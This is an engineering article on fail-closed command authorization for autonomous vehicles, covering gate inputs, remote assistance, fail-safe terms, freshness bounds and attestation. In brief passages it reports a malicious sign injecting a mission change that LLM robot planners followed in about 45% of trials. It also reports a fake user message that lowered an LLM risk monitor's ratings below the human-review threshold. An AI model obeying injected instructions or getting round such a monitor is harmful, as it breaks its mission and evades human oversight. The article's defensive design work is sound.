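# Fail-Closed Command Authorization for Autonomous Vehicles: What Should Happen When Approval, Identity or Vehicle-State Inputs Are Lost

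## The command gate and the three inputs it trusts

The software in an automated vehicle detects the road and traffic, plans a path, and operates the steering, brakes and drive with nobody at the wheel. Command authorization decides whether a proposed action may reach those controls. Most proposals come from planning software, but some come from a person in a remote operations centre, and in some experimental robots a large language model drafts the plan. Any of these sources can be wrong, and an attacker can imitate or mislead some of them. Designers can therefore route every command through one component, the command gate, which sits between all the sources and the controls.

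A command gate needs three permission inputs before it lets a command through: an approval (a decision by an authorized person or service that the command may go ahead), identity evidence (proof of who issued the command or approval, and for which vehicle) and the vehicle state (measured facts such as speed, gear and position). Its decisions are only as reliable as these inputs. A gate is fail-closed if it refuses a command whenever a required input is missing, stale or invalid.

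### How a command reaches the wheels

In the public *Control component design* document for Autoware, an open-source driving system, planning software produces a trajectory, and a component called the trajectory follower turns it into a control command. The command contains a target steering angle, the rate at which the wheels should turn to it, and a target velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). It goes to the vehicle command gate and then to an adapter, which converts the generic values into pedal positions and steering commands for the particular vehicle. The vehicle interface sends these to the actuators, the hardware that turns the wheels and applies the brakes.

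The word "controller" can refer to components on either side of the gate. The trajectory follower is upstream. The vehicle's own steering and brake electronics, which the gate protects, are downstream.

Autoware's *vehicle_cmd_gate* describes three jobs that the default gate does. It selects one source among the trajectory follower, an external operator and an emergency handler, and forwards only that source's commands. It clips abnormal values, such as a steering rate beyond a fixed limit. It also takes an engage signal. TIER IV's *Vehicle Cmd Gate*, an older design page, says the gate passes no input command until someone sends engage as true. Engage is a very broad approval because it allows driving in general and isn't tied to any particular manoeuvre.

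Vehicle state comes in through the operation mode, which can be stop, autonomous, local or remote. According to Autoware's *Operation mode*, autonomous mode is available only while the diagnostics for the map, localization, planning, perception, control, vehicle and system are all in order. A request to enter an unavailable mode fails with an error.

The gate also monitors heartbeats, messages that repeat at a fixed rate so that their absence reveals a dead link or component. Autoware's *Heartbeat* describes one that Autoware sends to outside applications ten times a second, with a timestamp and a sequence number that let the receiver detect delay, wrong order and loss. The gate has two timeout parameters, `system_emergency_heartbeat_timeout` for Autoware's own emergency system and `external_emergency_stop_heartbeat_timeout` for an outside module that can trigger a stop. A third parameter,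 `check_external_emergency_heartbeat`, turns the outside check on or off. The check is on by default, and the gate will not start without that heartbeat unless the check is off. An integrator whose vehicle has no external emergency stop must therefore switch it off by hand.

The response to a loss of ordinary commands depends on which gate the integrator has chosen. Autoware's */control/command/control_cmd* specifies a normal rate of about 33 commands per second, and the default gate forwards each one as it arrives. This gate generates its own stop command only when the system emergency heartbeat times out or an external emergency stop is active. If the trajectory follower stops sending commands, the gate sends none either, and the specification makes the vehicle responsible for carrying out an emergency stop. A separate monitor reports an error after one second without a message, by which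 time a van at 50 km/h has travelled about 14 metres. Autoware's alternative gate, which integrators can select at launch, must detect a timeout for each command source and switch to a built-in stop command when the selected source is unavailable. A tester can then examine the response to lost commands in one place, inside the gate.

Neither gate provides complete authorization. The documented inputs to the default gate indicate the type of source sending a command, whether driving is engaged and whether certain heartbeats are still arriving. They include no proof of who sent the command and no record that anyone approved the manoeuvre at that location. A gate that requires such evidence has to be built on top of Autoware or alongside it.

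### A delivery van at a closed lane

A driverless delivery van, for example, might reach roadworks that have closed its lane on a two-lane street. It can pass only by crossing the centre line into the lane for oncoming traffic, so it stops at the barrier and requests permission from a remote operator.

Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee behind the standard definitions of driving automation, described nearly the same situation in an SAE International interview, *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021). A double-parked vehicle blocks the lane, and a person in the operations centre can respond in one of two ways. In remote driving, that person steers and brakes the blocked vehicle over a wireless link, watching through its cameras. In remote assistance, the person sends instructions and the vehicle carries out the pass on its own. BSI (2023), the British standards body, similarly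 limits remote assistance to providing information or advice when an event calls for it, and excludes both the driving task and any immediate safety-critical intervention.

Companies differ on whether remote staff may drive the car. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, told a US senator that its remote staff advise and do not drive. Business Day's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty at a time, that they typically answer within seconds, and that the car can reject their suggestions. Some US staff can also prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 3 km/h to clear a traffic lane, though Waymo said this had happened only in training. Tesla's operators may take direct control as a last resort, at up to 10 mph, according to a company letter quoted in Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely*.

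The gate receives different traffic under remote driving and remote assistance. A remote driver sends a continuous stream. In Autoware's *Manual control*, the operator's application repeatedly sends both driving commands and a heartbeat, and the vehicle must be able to reach a safe state if communication fails. A remote assistant sends a single answer, after which silence on the link may be normal. Losing the link is also more serious in remote driving, because the vehicle no longer has a driver. Under remote assistance, the automated system is still driving and can bring the vehicle to a stop. The delivery van uses remote assistance, so the operator grants or refuses permission and the van drives itself.

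### What the gate needs before it says yes

In the van's case, approval is the operator's decision to let it pass the barrier using the oncoming lane. German law already includes such an approval step. Vehicles with autonomous driving functions there have a "technical supervision", a natural person who need not watch constantly. According to slides from the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport, *German and European Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024), the system must be able to alert that person when they need to approve a driving manoeuvre. According to a Library of Congress summary (2021), the vehicle's registered keeper must also store the number and times of these authorizations, which gives investigators a record to check after an accident.

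Identity evidence shows who sent the approval and which vehicle it is for. For the van, it could be a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce, on a message that contains the van's identification number. Even a genuine approval from a genuine operator is not valid for this van if the operator meant it for another one.

Vehicle state is the evidence that the van's position and motion match what the operator believes, such as a measured speed of zero at the barrier. The operator depends on the same data. Autoware's *Vehicle monitoring* describes status messages that give a remote operator the vehicle's position and velocity. If those are wrong, an honest and competent operator may approve a manoeuvre for a situation that does not exist.

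Put together, the gate needs to establish the following before it permits the van to cross the line:

- An operator has approved this manoeuvre, at this barrier, and has not withdrawn the approval.
- The approval came from someone entitled to give it, and it names this van.
- The approval is recent enough that the road it describes is still likely to be the road ahead.
- The van is standing at the barrier, in the expected gear, with its steering, brakes and sensors working.
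- The command now at the gate matches what the operator approved, in path, direction and speed limit.

The last item is easy to overlook. An approval and a command are separate messages from separate sources, and planning software can produce a new path after the operator has answered. A gate that checks only whether some approval exists would let the new path through.

### Authorization and physical safety

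Whether someone with the right to authorize a command has done so is a separate question from whether the command is physically safe to carry out. Suppose a van needs an operator's approval to cross into the oncoming lane. If it crosses before the operator replies, the manoeuvre is unauthorized, even if the street is deserted and nobody is hurt. The operator's approval would not establish that the lane is empty, and if a motorcycle came round the bend a second later, the manoeuvre would be authorized but dangerous.

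*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) formally distinguishes safety from authorization for robots that take their plans from a language model. It defines safety as a function S(s, a), which equals 1 when action a is safe in state s, and authorization as a set Π(s, t), which contains the actions that the mission permits in state s at time t. The robot may carry out an action only if S(s, a) = 1 and a belongs to Π(s, t). Both tests depend on the state s, so a gate that checks only permission still needs to measure the vehicle's state. Authorization also depends on time, so a permission can lapse while the state stays the same.

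Chepuri and Srivastava illustrate a harmless but unauthorized action with a robot ordered to deliver a package to Room 101. A malicious sign gives the destination as Room 103, and the robot can travel there without hitting anything or breaking a speed limit, so a check for physical safety alone would not stop it. In 240 trials with two language models as planners, the models followed an injected change of mission 109 times, or about 45%. The authorization gate rejected all 109 of the resulting actions. A fixed rule that compares each action with a signed mission should reject every mismatch, so the perfect score is less impressive than it looks, and Chepuri and Srivastava call the results preliminary. The 45% figure is more useful because it suggests how often a planner of this type might propose an unauthorized action when an attacker is trying to make it do so.

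The opposite failure happened on a public road in Austin, Texas, in January 2026, when a Waymo vehicle stopped for a school bus and sent a query to remote assistance asking whether it was a school bus with active signals. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that an agent in Michigan answered "No". The vehicle then drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still extended. There was no crash. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) recounts that the case came after a December recall, which followed reports from Texas officials of at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year.

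The agent's answer had the effect of an approval, although the agent only answered a question of fact and the car made the driving decision, which is how Waymo describes the division of labour. A gate that checked only whether a genuine agent had replied to the right vehicle would have accepted the answer. Better identity evidence would not have helped, because the answer itself was false. An independent safety check might have helped if it could act on the extended stop arms regardless of what the agent said.

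### Refusals and failed evidence

The van's request can fail to get a usable approval for several reasons, and a gate that records them all as "not approved" discards information the vehicle and its operators need.

| Condition of the input | What it looks like for the van |
|---|---|
| Refusal | The operator answers that the van must not pass. |
| Missing | No answer arrives, or the speed sensor sends nothing. |
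| Stale | A valid approval arrives, but the operator gave it several minutes ago. |
| Invalid | The signature fails its check, or the approval names another van. |
| Contradictory | One sensor shows the van standing still while another shows it rolling. |

A refusal means that the link worked and a person looked at the scene and said no, so the van should not keep asking until someone gives a different answer. A missing answer does not reflect any judgement about the road. An invalid answer may come from a software fault or an attack, and someone should investigate which.

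Autoware's *Cooperation*, a design for operator decisions that its developers have not yet released as a working interface, distinguishes a refusal from no answer. The operator's decision on a manoeuvre such as a lane change can be "activate", "deactivate", "autonomous" (the software should decide) or "none", the value before the operator answers. A policy setting determines the effect of "none". Under "required", it has the same effect as "deactivate", and the vehicle keeps its lane. Under "optional", the vehicle follows its own software's decision, which may be to go. This one setting applies to every manoeuvre of that type, and it can determine whether a van whose operator has not answered waits at the barrier or drives into the oncoming lane. Only "required" is fail-closed for a manoeuvre that needs permission.

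Autoware treats silence more strictly in its messages for entering an area that a facility controls, such as a depot. Entry permission works as a lock that the vehicle acquires. The vehicle must assume it does not hold the lock until it receives a status message with the same sequence number as its request. The sequence number also prevents the vehicle from mistaking the answer to an earlier request for the answer to the current one.

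Late data and out-of-order data also need different handling. Autoware.Auto's *Vehicle interface failure analysis*, an older analysis, prescribes a safe stop when data fail to arrive in time. Waiting through a total loss of data would be reckless. For messages that arrive out of order, it has the software track the latest timestamp and ignore anything older, which avoids stopping the vehicle needlessly for each one.

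Contradiction is the hardest of these conditions to detect, because each input can pass its own checks. In Austin, the car had enough evidence of a school bus to stop and ask, but the agent's answer contradicted that evidence. A gate can detect and handle such a conflict only if its designers have specified which inputs it compares and what it does when a person and a sensor disagree.

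## What fail-closed means for a vehicle that is moving

A fail-closed gate permits a command only if every required check returns true. A check can return true, false or unknown, and the gate treats unknown as false. If the signature check crashes halfway through, for example, the gate refuses the van at the closed lane just as it would if the operator had said no.

### Every check must return true

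For a command c at time t, the rule is:

Permit(c, t) = [g₁ = 1] ∧ [g₂ = 1] ∧ … ∧ [gₙ = 1]

Each g is one check, such as "the approval names this van". Its value is 1 if the check passes, 0 if it fails, and ⊥ if the result is unknown or the check never ran. The sign ∧ means "and", so a single 0 or ⊥ makes the whole expression false.

*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) proposes this kind of rule for AI agents that do high-risk work and calls it non-compensatory, meaning that good results on other checks cannot make up for a mandatory check that failed or returned unknown. In the van's case, a valid signature from the right operator does not make up for a missing speed reading.

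The usual alternative is a risk score. The software adds up the weights of the warning signs it finds and allows the action if the total is below a threshold. Zabolotnii tests a published example with weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and a threshold of 0.6. Suppose the van used that threshold and applied those weights to a missing approval (0.45), invalid identity evidence (0.30) and an unknown vehicle state (0.25). It would still go if only the approval were missing, for a score of 0.45, or if the identity evidence were invalid and the vehicle state unknown, for a score of 0.55.

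Zabolotnii compared the two rules on constructed cases in which a coding agent proposes to change a file. Of 63 violations that called for a block, the score with the published settings let 56 through and the conjunction let none through. The gap came from the settings, because with better weights and a lower threshold the score made the same decision as the conjunction on every case. Zabolotnii proves that, for yes-or-no warning signs, the two rules agree if and only if the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, because any one sign is then enough for a refusal. A score tuned this way adds arithmetic without changing the decisions, and a later engineer can break the match by changing one number.

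Neither rule catches a fault that no check looks for. When a different company's AI model wrote 79 new violations without seeing the gate, both rules let 35 of them through. Some of those were outside the checks' intended scope, but Zabolotnii counts 16 misses out of 62 violations within that scope. These rates come from software development and are weak evidence about driving, but the underlying problem also applies to vehicles. If a vehicle gate doesn't check that the command matches the approved path, it can fail closed on everything it does check and still let the wrong path through.

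The required checks also vary by command. *From Intent to Action* (2026), a benchmark for language models that authorize spoken commands in cars, contains similar commands whose correct decision depends on the speaker, the source and the vehicle's state. Designers will want to mark some checks as not applicable to some commands, which makes it easy to weaken the gate. In Zabolotnii's scheme, an omitted check counts as passed only if the policy records the omission's scope and reason. Under that rule, an integrator who switched off Autoware's external heartbeat check would have to write down why.

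The gate that Chepuri and Srivastava designed for robots also requires every check to pass, but it still leaves room for choice because a signed mission can list alternatives, such as either of two corridors. The planner cannot add a third corridor after the mission is signed.

### Why the wording of a rule matters

The idea comes from computer security. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight design principles, including one it calls "fail-safe defaults" and traces to a suggestion by E. Glaser in 1965. Under this principle, a system denies access by default and specifies the conditions under which it grants access. This is partly a safeguard against design mistakes. A mistake in a mechanism that grants permission usually results in a refusal, which people notice quickly because they cannot do their work, whereas a mistake in a mechanism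 that excludes people usually lets somebody in, which can go unnoticed for years.

The same choice comes up whenever an engineer writes a rule for a vehicle. Suppose the van should shift into reverse only while standing still. The engineer could write "refuse if moving" or "permit only if stationary". The two rules give the same result in every test with a working speed sensor.

| Measured speed | "Refuse if moving" | "Permit only if stationary" |
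|---|---|---|
| 0 km/h | Permits | Permits |
| 12 km/h | Refuses | Refuses |
| Unknown | Permits | Refuses |

Ordinary code can let a command through when the speed reading fails. Many programming languages represent a failed measurement as a special "not a number" value, and a comparison such as `speed > 0` returns false for that value. Code that refuses a command only when `speed > 0` is true will therefore permit it, while code that permits a command only when `speed == 0` is true will refuse it. Both versions will permit the command if an upstream component replaces a missing reading with zero, so the software has to keep "unknown" and "zero" distinct until it checks the command.

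Some motion planners treat gaps in perception similarly. The review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a method that places obstacles in an area the sensors cannot see, so that the planner avoids the area as if it were occupied.

The default must also cover cases where the deciding software gives no usable answer. A draft access-control standard from OASIS, an industry standards body, separates the component that decides from the component that enforces the decision. The deciding component can return four results: Permit, Deny, Indeterminate (for instance, because an attribute is missing or the network failed) and NotApplicable, which means that no policy covers the request. The enforcing component's bias determines what happens in the uncertain cases. According to a message in the archives of the OASIS committee for XACML, the earlier standard,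 a deny-biased component turns every kind of Indeterminate into a denial. A permit-biased component allows the request in the uncertain cases. In OASIS's *Base and Permit-biased PEPs*, a mailing-list discussion, one participant understands the rule to mean that such a component lets a request through even if it receives no answer at all.

A vehicle gate needs the deny bias in the last component before the controls, because that component has to refuse commands even when the deciding software has crashed. Chepuri and Srivastava warn against passing the planner's raw command to the controller after such a crash. The component also needs to refuse when the decision is NotApplicable, since that result covers commands the policy's writers did not anticipate.

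### Fail-closed, fail-secure, fail-safe and fail-operational

Saltzer and Schroeder use "fail-safe" to mean roughly what vehicle engineers would call "fail-closed". When vehicle engineers say "fail-safe", they are talking about physical danger, so a system can be fail-closed without being fail-safe. A fire exit with an electric lock shows how four similar terms differ.

| Term | What it describes | Fire exit during a power cut | Car at 110 km/h |
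|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-closed | The decision when evidence is missing | The system cannot check a badge and refuses entry | The gate cannot verify an approval and refuses the manoeuvre |
| Fail-secure | Protection against intruders after a fault | The lock holds against people outside | The car shuts out a remote-control channel after its identity checks fail |
| Fail-safe | Physical risk after a fault | People inside can get out | The car ends its trip and stops where the risk is acceptable |
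| Fail-operational | Continued function after a fault | A battery keeps the lock and badge reader working | A second steering motor takes over the whole job |

A real fire exit has several of these properties. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* uses a shop's emergency exit to illustrate fail-safe defaults, since people outside cannot come in through it and people inside may use it only in an emergency. This works because entry and exit have separate mechanisms, with a key or badge needed to open the door from outside and a bar that anyone can push from inside.

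Failing closed is harder for a car because the car is moving. At 110 km/h, it covers about 31 metres every second. The gate can refuse one lane change and let the automated system keep driving in the current lane, but nobody is steering if the gate refuses by sending no commands at all.

Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, offer definitions that make this difference precise. They define a safe state as one in which a system poses no unreasonable risk, and they classify a system by how it behaves under a particular combination of faults:

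- A fail-operational system stays in a safe state and keeps working at full performance.
- A fail-degraded system stays in a safe state and keeps working, but below its normal performance.
- A fail-safe system stops its normal function and moves to a well-defined condition that keeps it in a safe state.
- A fail-unsafe system cannot maintain a safe state.

By these definitions, a gate that blocked all steering commands at 110 km/h would make the car fail-unsafe, even if the gate worked as specified.

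Stolte and colleagues work through an example of a car whose fully electronic steering has two motors. After a fault, motor A stops applying force, which makes that motor fail-safe. Whether the steering as a whole is safe depends on motor B. The steering is fail-operational if B can supply all the force the car needs, and fail-degraded if B can supply less than that but still enough to drive safely. Engineers have to judge a closed gate the same way, by looking at which of the vehicle's parts can still control it.

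Any specification that uses the terms "fail-safe" or "fail-operational" needs to define them. Stolte and colleagues found that neither term is defined in ISO 26262, the main safety standard for road-vehicle electronics, or SAE J3016, the standard for levels of driving automation. They also found that published definitions conflict. Some engineers call a system "fail-operational" if it continues to work normally after a fault, and others if it keeps working only until it has reached a safe stop. A buyer and a supplier could therefore agree on a "fail-operational" vehicle but expect it to behave very differently after a fault.

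### Refusing a command and interrupting a movement

A refusal only delays the van while it waits at the barrier, but it can strand the van once it is in the oncoming lane. Suppose the roadworks are 30 metres long and the van passes them at 15 km/h, which takes about seven seconds. If its permission lapses after three seconds, the van needs roughly four more seconds to return to its own lane. If it stops instead, it stands in front of oncoming traffic until someone restores the link.

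This is easy to get wrong because the control software treats every command as new, even in the middle of a manoeuvre. Autoware's trajectory follower sends about 33 commands per second, so the pass consists of about 240 commands. A gate that requires a current approval for each one will interrupt the van within about 30 milliseconds of the lapse, although its designers may have thought the rule applied only to starting the manoeuvre.

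Checking the approval only once, at the start, is also dangerous, because an operator who then sees a motorcycle coming cannot call the van back. Designers therefore have to decide which checks apply only at the start, which continue throughout, and when finishing the pass becomes safer than abandoning it. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a review of methods for authorizing robot actions at run time, adds that a correct block is not good enough if it arrives after the machine is physically committed to the action. Besides authorizing or blocking an action, the review says, a gate can modify it, escalate it to someone else or switch to a fallback.

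When a command is refused, a stationary van can stay where it is, but a moving van must still act, for example by braking, pulling in or finishing the pass. That action also needs authorization. If the approval must come over the link that has just failed, the gate cannot authorize any response.

### The argument for refusal, tested on a railway crossing

The case for refusing a command when permission is missing rests on three premises:

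1. The gate cannot distinguish permission that was lost on the way from permission that the operator refused.
2. An unauthorized command does more harm than a withheld one.
3. A safe alternative to the command exists.

If all three assumptions are true, the gate should refuse. They are reasonable at the roadworks. The van has no information about what the operator would have answered, a head-on collision is much worse than a late parcel, and the van can wait at the barrier.

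Suppose the van follows other traffic over a railway crossing and a car breaks down in front of it, leaving the van standing on the rails. The van requests permission to drive around the car using the oncoming lane. The operator sends "proceed", but the link fails before the message arrives.

The gate can distinguish an explicit refusal from an absence of messages and record which occurred. If the heartbeat has stopped, a broken link is the more likely explanation for the silence, but the gate still cannot recover a message that never arrived. The operator could have sent "do not pass, a truck is coming". If silence counted as permission, an attacker could also turn a refusal into an approval by jamming the radio link.

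Withholding the command could be the more harmful choice when the van is on the rail crossing, because it may leave the van in front of a train. Zabolotnii warns of the same problem in other fields, where a fail-closed policy can cause harm through delayed care, denied service and downtime.

The premise about a safe alternative also fails, at least if the only alternative is to stay put. Regulators and standards bodies use the term "minimal risk condition" for the stable, stopped state that a vehicle reaches when it cannot continue its trip. One draft standard that Stolte and colleagues examined equates this condition with a safe state. A technical report, ISO/TR 4804, distinguishes the two, and Stolte and colleagues conclude that a minimal risk condition is not necessarily safe. The van on the rails, for example, is stopped and stable but in serious danger.

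The argument therefore gives no reason to keep the van on the crossing. The danger from the train justifies getting off the rails, and rolling forward or backward a few metres might be enough. The command the van originally proposed, driving around the broken-down car, needs further justification because it could take the van into oncoming traffic.

### When refusal costs more than permission

A simple calculation shows where the balance changes. A false permit is a command that the gate lets through and should have stopped. A false refusal is a command that the gate stops and should have let through. Let p be the probability, given everything the gate has received, that the command is one it should stop. Refusal has the lower expected cost if:

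p × (harm of a false permit) > (1 − p) × (harm of a false refusal)

The same condition, rearranged, gives a threshold for p:

p > (harm of a false refusal) ÷ (harm of a false permit + harm of a false refusal)

The numbers below are invented for illustration, in arbitrary units of harm. A false permit causes 1,000 units, a delay causes 5 and a collision with a train causes 10,000. On the crossing, the expected harm of a false refusal is 5 plus 10,000 times the chance that a train comes before the van gets clear.

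| Situation | p | Harm of a false refusal | Expected cost of permitting | Expected cost of refusing | Lower cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier at the roadworks | 2% | 5 | 20 | 4.9 | Refuse |
| Crossing, 5% chance of a train | 2% | 505 | 20 | 494.9 | Permit |
| Crossing, 0.1% chance of a train | 2% | 15 | 20 | 14.7 | Refuse |
| Crossing, 5% chance of a train, suspected attack | 50% | 505 | 500 | 252.5 | Refuse |

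At the barrier, refusal is the better choice whenever p is above about 0.5%. On the crossing, with a 5% chance of a train, refusal is better only if p exceeds about 34%. With p at 2%, proceeding becomes the better choice once the chance of a train reaches roughly 0.15%, so the decision depends on a small probability. A suspected attack makes refusal the better choice again, because an attacker can choose when the link fails, and losing permission at a moment that suits an attacker is itself evidence that something is wrong.

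In the table, the gate can only pass the original command or leave the van where it is. It could also allow a short, slow move off the rails. In the suspected-attack case, the original command is worse than staying put, but the limited move would be better if a mistaken one caused a loss of 50 instead of 1,000. Its expected loss would then be 25, against 252.5 for staying put.

A gate could in principle run this calculation during the trip, but it would rarely have a trustworthy value for p or for the chance of a train. A live estimate would also bring back the compensating score, because a low enough danger estimate would make up for a missing approval. Attackers can influence such estimates. Zabolotnii reports a research system that used a language model to rate the risk of an agent's actions out of 10 and held any action rated 3 or above for a human decision. Inserting a fake user message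 lowered a harmful action's average rating from 8.1 to 3.7, and in 12 of the 30 runs the rating was too low to trigger human review.

It is safer for designers to weigh the risks in advance, when they have time to consult railway engineers and argue about the numbers, then give the gate the resulting short list of permitted actions.

### Protective actions

A protective action is one that designers authorize in advance, so the vehicle needs no fresh approval to carry it out. In Chepuri and Srivastava's design, the gate fails closed for ordinary mission actions, including when its inputs are stale or its policy checker raises an error. A separate policy allows a small set of protective actions. The robot can stop moving, release a dangerous force, return to a marked safe position or ask a person for help.

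These actions still go through the gate. A standing rule provides the approval in advance, and the remaining checks must return true, as for any other command. For example, a rule for leaving a railway crossing might permit the van one movement of at most 15 metres at walking pace, if its measured position is on a mapped crossing and its own sensors show a clear path. The rule would not permit the van to continue its delivery.

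Without such limits, the list becomes a way around the gate. Chepuri and Srivastava found an example in their own tests. They intended a robot to return to its base only when a trusted measurement showed a low battery, but they left that condition out of the policy. In an early trial, the gate correctly applied the policy as written and accepted a return to base. After they added the missing condition to the list and replayed the action, the gate rejected it.

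Several restrictions make this kind of misuse harder. The trigger should be a measurement from a trusted source rather than the planner's claim that there is an emergency, since Chepuri and Srivastava treat false emergency messages as a standard form of attack. The speed and distance limits should be in the policy, where the planner cannot change them. The van should also need a new approval before it repeats the action, because a planner that could repeat a 15-metre movement without limit could drive across a city. Recording every use and immediately alerting the operator would make routine use noticeable while keeping the action available in an emergency.

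Even stopping needs some protection. An attacker who can trigger stops repeatedly can keep a vehicle out of service without making it do anything unauthorized, so designers must also decide who may order a stop.

The restrictions also have a drawback, because each condition on a protective action adds a check that can return unknown. If the van has lost its position, it cannot establish that it is on a crossing, so the rule for leaving the crossing will not apply when it is needed. Designers can reduce this problem by basing each protective action on as few inputs as possible, and on inputs that are unlikely to fail together with the link. Braking in a straight line needs very little information, but moving off the rails needs a position, a clear path and working steering, so in some failures the van can stop but cannot safely do anything else.

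## How old evidence may be before the gate must close

A gate usually has to infer that an input has failed, because a radio without power, for example, cannot send a fault report. *Which ◇P Algorithm is Suitable for You?* (Wang, Schiller and Chiasserini, 2026) explains that a computer that receives no messages from another cannot determine whether the other has crashed or is slow. Every gate therefore needs a time limit, after which it treats a silent input as missing.

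Without an age limit, an old command can stay in force. *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (2024) describes an early test in which a robot went out of range just before it received a stop command, and its motor controller kept carrying out the last message. The researchers added a watchdog, a timer on the motor board that shuts off the motors after one second without a signal. The sender now has to keep transmitting even when the commanded speed is zero, because otherwise an order to stand still would be indistinguishable from a lost link.

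Timers belong at both ends of a connection. On the research vehicle in *ZeloS* (2025), the main computer stops all the drive modules if a safety-relevant message is overdue, and each drive module stops by itself if it no longer receives commands from the main computer. A command gate needs the same arrangement because it cannot close itself if it has crashed.

### Evidence age, decision latency and the deadline

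Evidence also gets older between messages while every component is working. Four quantities describe the problem:

- **Evidence age** is the time between the making of a piece of evidence and the decision that uses it.
- The **freshness bound** is the greatest evidence age the gate accepts.
- **Decision latency** is the time between a request and the decision on it.
- The **deadline** is the latest time at which the decision is still useful. The vehicle's motion sets it: a vehicle 100 metres from a junction at 80 km/h gets there in 4.5 seconds.

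Evidence ages from the moment a component produces it, so a message that has just arrived can already be old. Software that goes by arrival order can miss this. Autoware's control interface, for instance, treats the last command it receives as the valid one, even if a command that arrived earlier has a later timestamp. A command delayed in the network could therefore replace a newer one.

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, from the internet standards body IETF, lists three ways to establish that evidence is fresh. The parties can use timestamps from synchronized clocks. The receiver can send a nonce, an unpredictable number that the sender must include in its answer to prove that it created the answer after the question. Or all parties can receive an epoch ID, a shared marker that changes periodically. Timestamps are the simplest to add to existing messages, but their reliability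 depends on the clocks.

### A vehicle asks for a green light

Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) studied these quantities together in *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action*. In their scenario, an emergency vehicle approaches a junction and sends a roadside unit a request to change the signal in the vehicle's favour. The gate is in the roadside unit and must decide before the vehicle arrives.

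The roadside unit must also show that its software is intact, because a tampered-with unit could grant any request. It does this through remote attestation, in which a computer produces evidence of what software it is running and a verifier checks that evidence against a policy.

The experiment combined a simulated vehicle with real security hardware, an arrangement called hardware-in-the-loop. Each request went through these steps:

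1. The driving simulator CARLA detected the vehicle entering a trigger zone and sent out a beacon.
2. A physical microcontroller, playing the part of the vehicle's on-board unit, replied with its hardware address and a digest (a short fingerprint) of its firmware.
3. The roadside unit, a Linux computer with a security chip, looked up the address and digest in a table of admitted units.
4. It then asked the verifier whether its own software had passed the latest check, and when the verifier's evidence was made.
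5. It sent its decision, and the simulator changed the signal if the answer was yes.

The microcontroller computed a new digest for every request, but the roadside unit's software check ran on a fixed cycle. The verifier's configuration set this attestation interval, T, to 2 seconds and allowed gaps of up to 10 seconds. Nikou and colleagues call the point in the cycle when a request arrives the phase, φ, which runs from 0 (just after a check) to 1 (just before the next). The evidence is then φT seconds old.

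If a check's timestamp was unavailable, the roadside unit recorded it as missing. Filling in the current time would have made evidence of unknown age look new.

### Two margins and four outcomes

Let tₐ be the time when the evidence was made, tᵣ the time of the request and t_d the time of the decision. D is the time budget that the vehicle's motion allows, and F is the freshness bound. Nikou and colleagues define two margins:

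Response margin = D − (t_d − tᵣ)

Freshness margin = F − (t_d − tₐ)

The response margin is the time left between the decision's arrival and the deadline. The freshness margin is how much older the evidence could have been without exceeding its age limit. The gate permits the request only if the integrity checks pass and neither margin is negative.

The figures below are invented. They are for a vehicle 100 metres away at 80 km/h, so D is 4.5 seconds. The freshness bound is 6 seconds.

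| Outcome | Integrity | Evidence age at request | Decision latency | Response margin | Freshness margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | Pass | 1.0 s | 0.4 s | 4.1 s | 4.6 s |
| Deny for integrity | Fail | 1.0 s | 0.4 s | 4.1 s | 4.6 s |
| Deny as stale | Pass | 5.8 s | 0.4 s | 4.1 s | −0.2 s |
| Deny as late | Pass | 0.5 s | 5.0 s | −0.5 s | 0.5 s |

The separate labels are useful because each type of denial needs a different fix. An integrity failure calls for a security investigation. Stale evidence calls for more frequent checks, and a late decision calls for a faster connection or an earlier request. A gate that reads only the verifier's current status would permit the request in the stale row, because the last check passed.

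Nikou and colleagues triggered the integrity denial on the hardware in two ways, by using an unregistered on-board unit and by modifying a protected file on the roadside unit. They derived the stale denials by calculation, and no late denial occurred.

### How far away the vehicle must ask

In 50 trials without extra network traffic, the median time from beacon to decision was 420 milliseconds. The 95th percentile was 559 milliseconds, and the slowest trial took 624 milliseconds. The attestation query took a median of 20 milliseconds, so most of the delay came from other parts of the loop.

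For the main analysis, Nikou and colleagues set the freshness bound equal to the time budget, F = D. At the moment of decision, the evidence is as old as it was at the request plus the decision latency L. The gate can therefore permit the request only if:

φT + L ≤ D

At a constant speed v, a vehicle at distance d has a budget of D = d ÷ v. Replacing L with Q, the 95th percentile of the measured latency, gives the shortest distance at which at least 95% of the measured decisions would have met both limits:

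d = v × (Q + φT)

At 110 km/h (30.6 metres per second), a vehicle needs about 17 metres (30.6 m/s × 0.559 s) if the evidence is created when the request is made, and 78 metres if the evidence is 2 seconds old.

| Evidence age at request | 50 km/h | 80 km/h | 110 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 8 m | 12 m | 17 m |
| 2 s | 36 m | 57 m | 78 m |
| 10 s | 147 m | 235 m | 323 m |

Nikou and colleagues also tested 60 combinations of distance (20 to 150 metres), speed and phase. They counted a combination as feasible if at least 95% of the latency samples satisfied the conditions. With a check every half second, 54 of the 60 were feasible. The count fell to 46 with a check every 2 seconds and to 24 with a check every 10 seconds, the longest gap the verifier allows.

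Slower decisions had an effect of similar size. At the 2-second interval, multiplying every measured latency by five cut the feasible combinations from 46 to 27. A fivefold slowdown is a drastic change to a network, but anyone who configures the verifier can change the interval. An engineer whose gate refuses too many genuine requests should therefore consider changing the interval before buying faster hardware.

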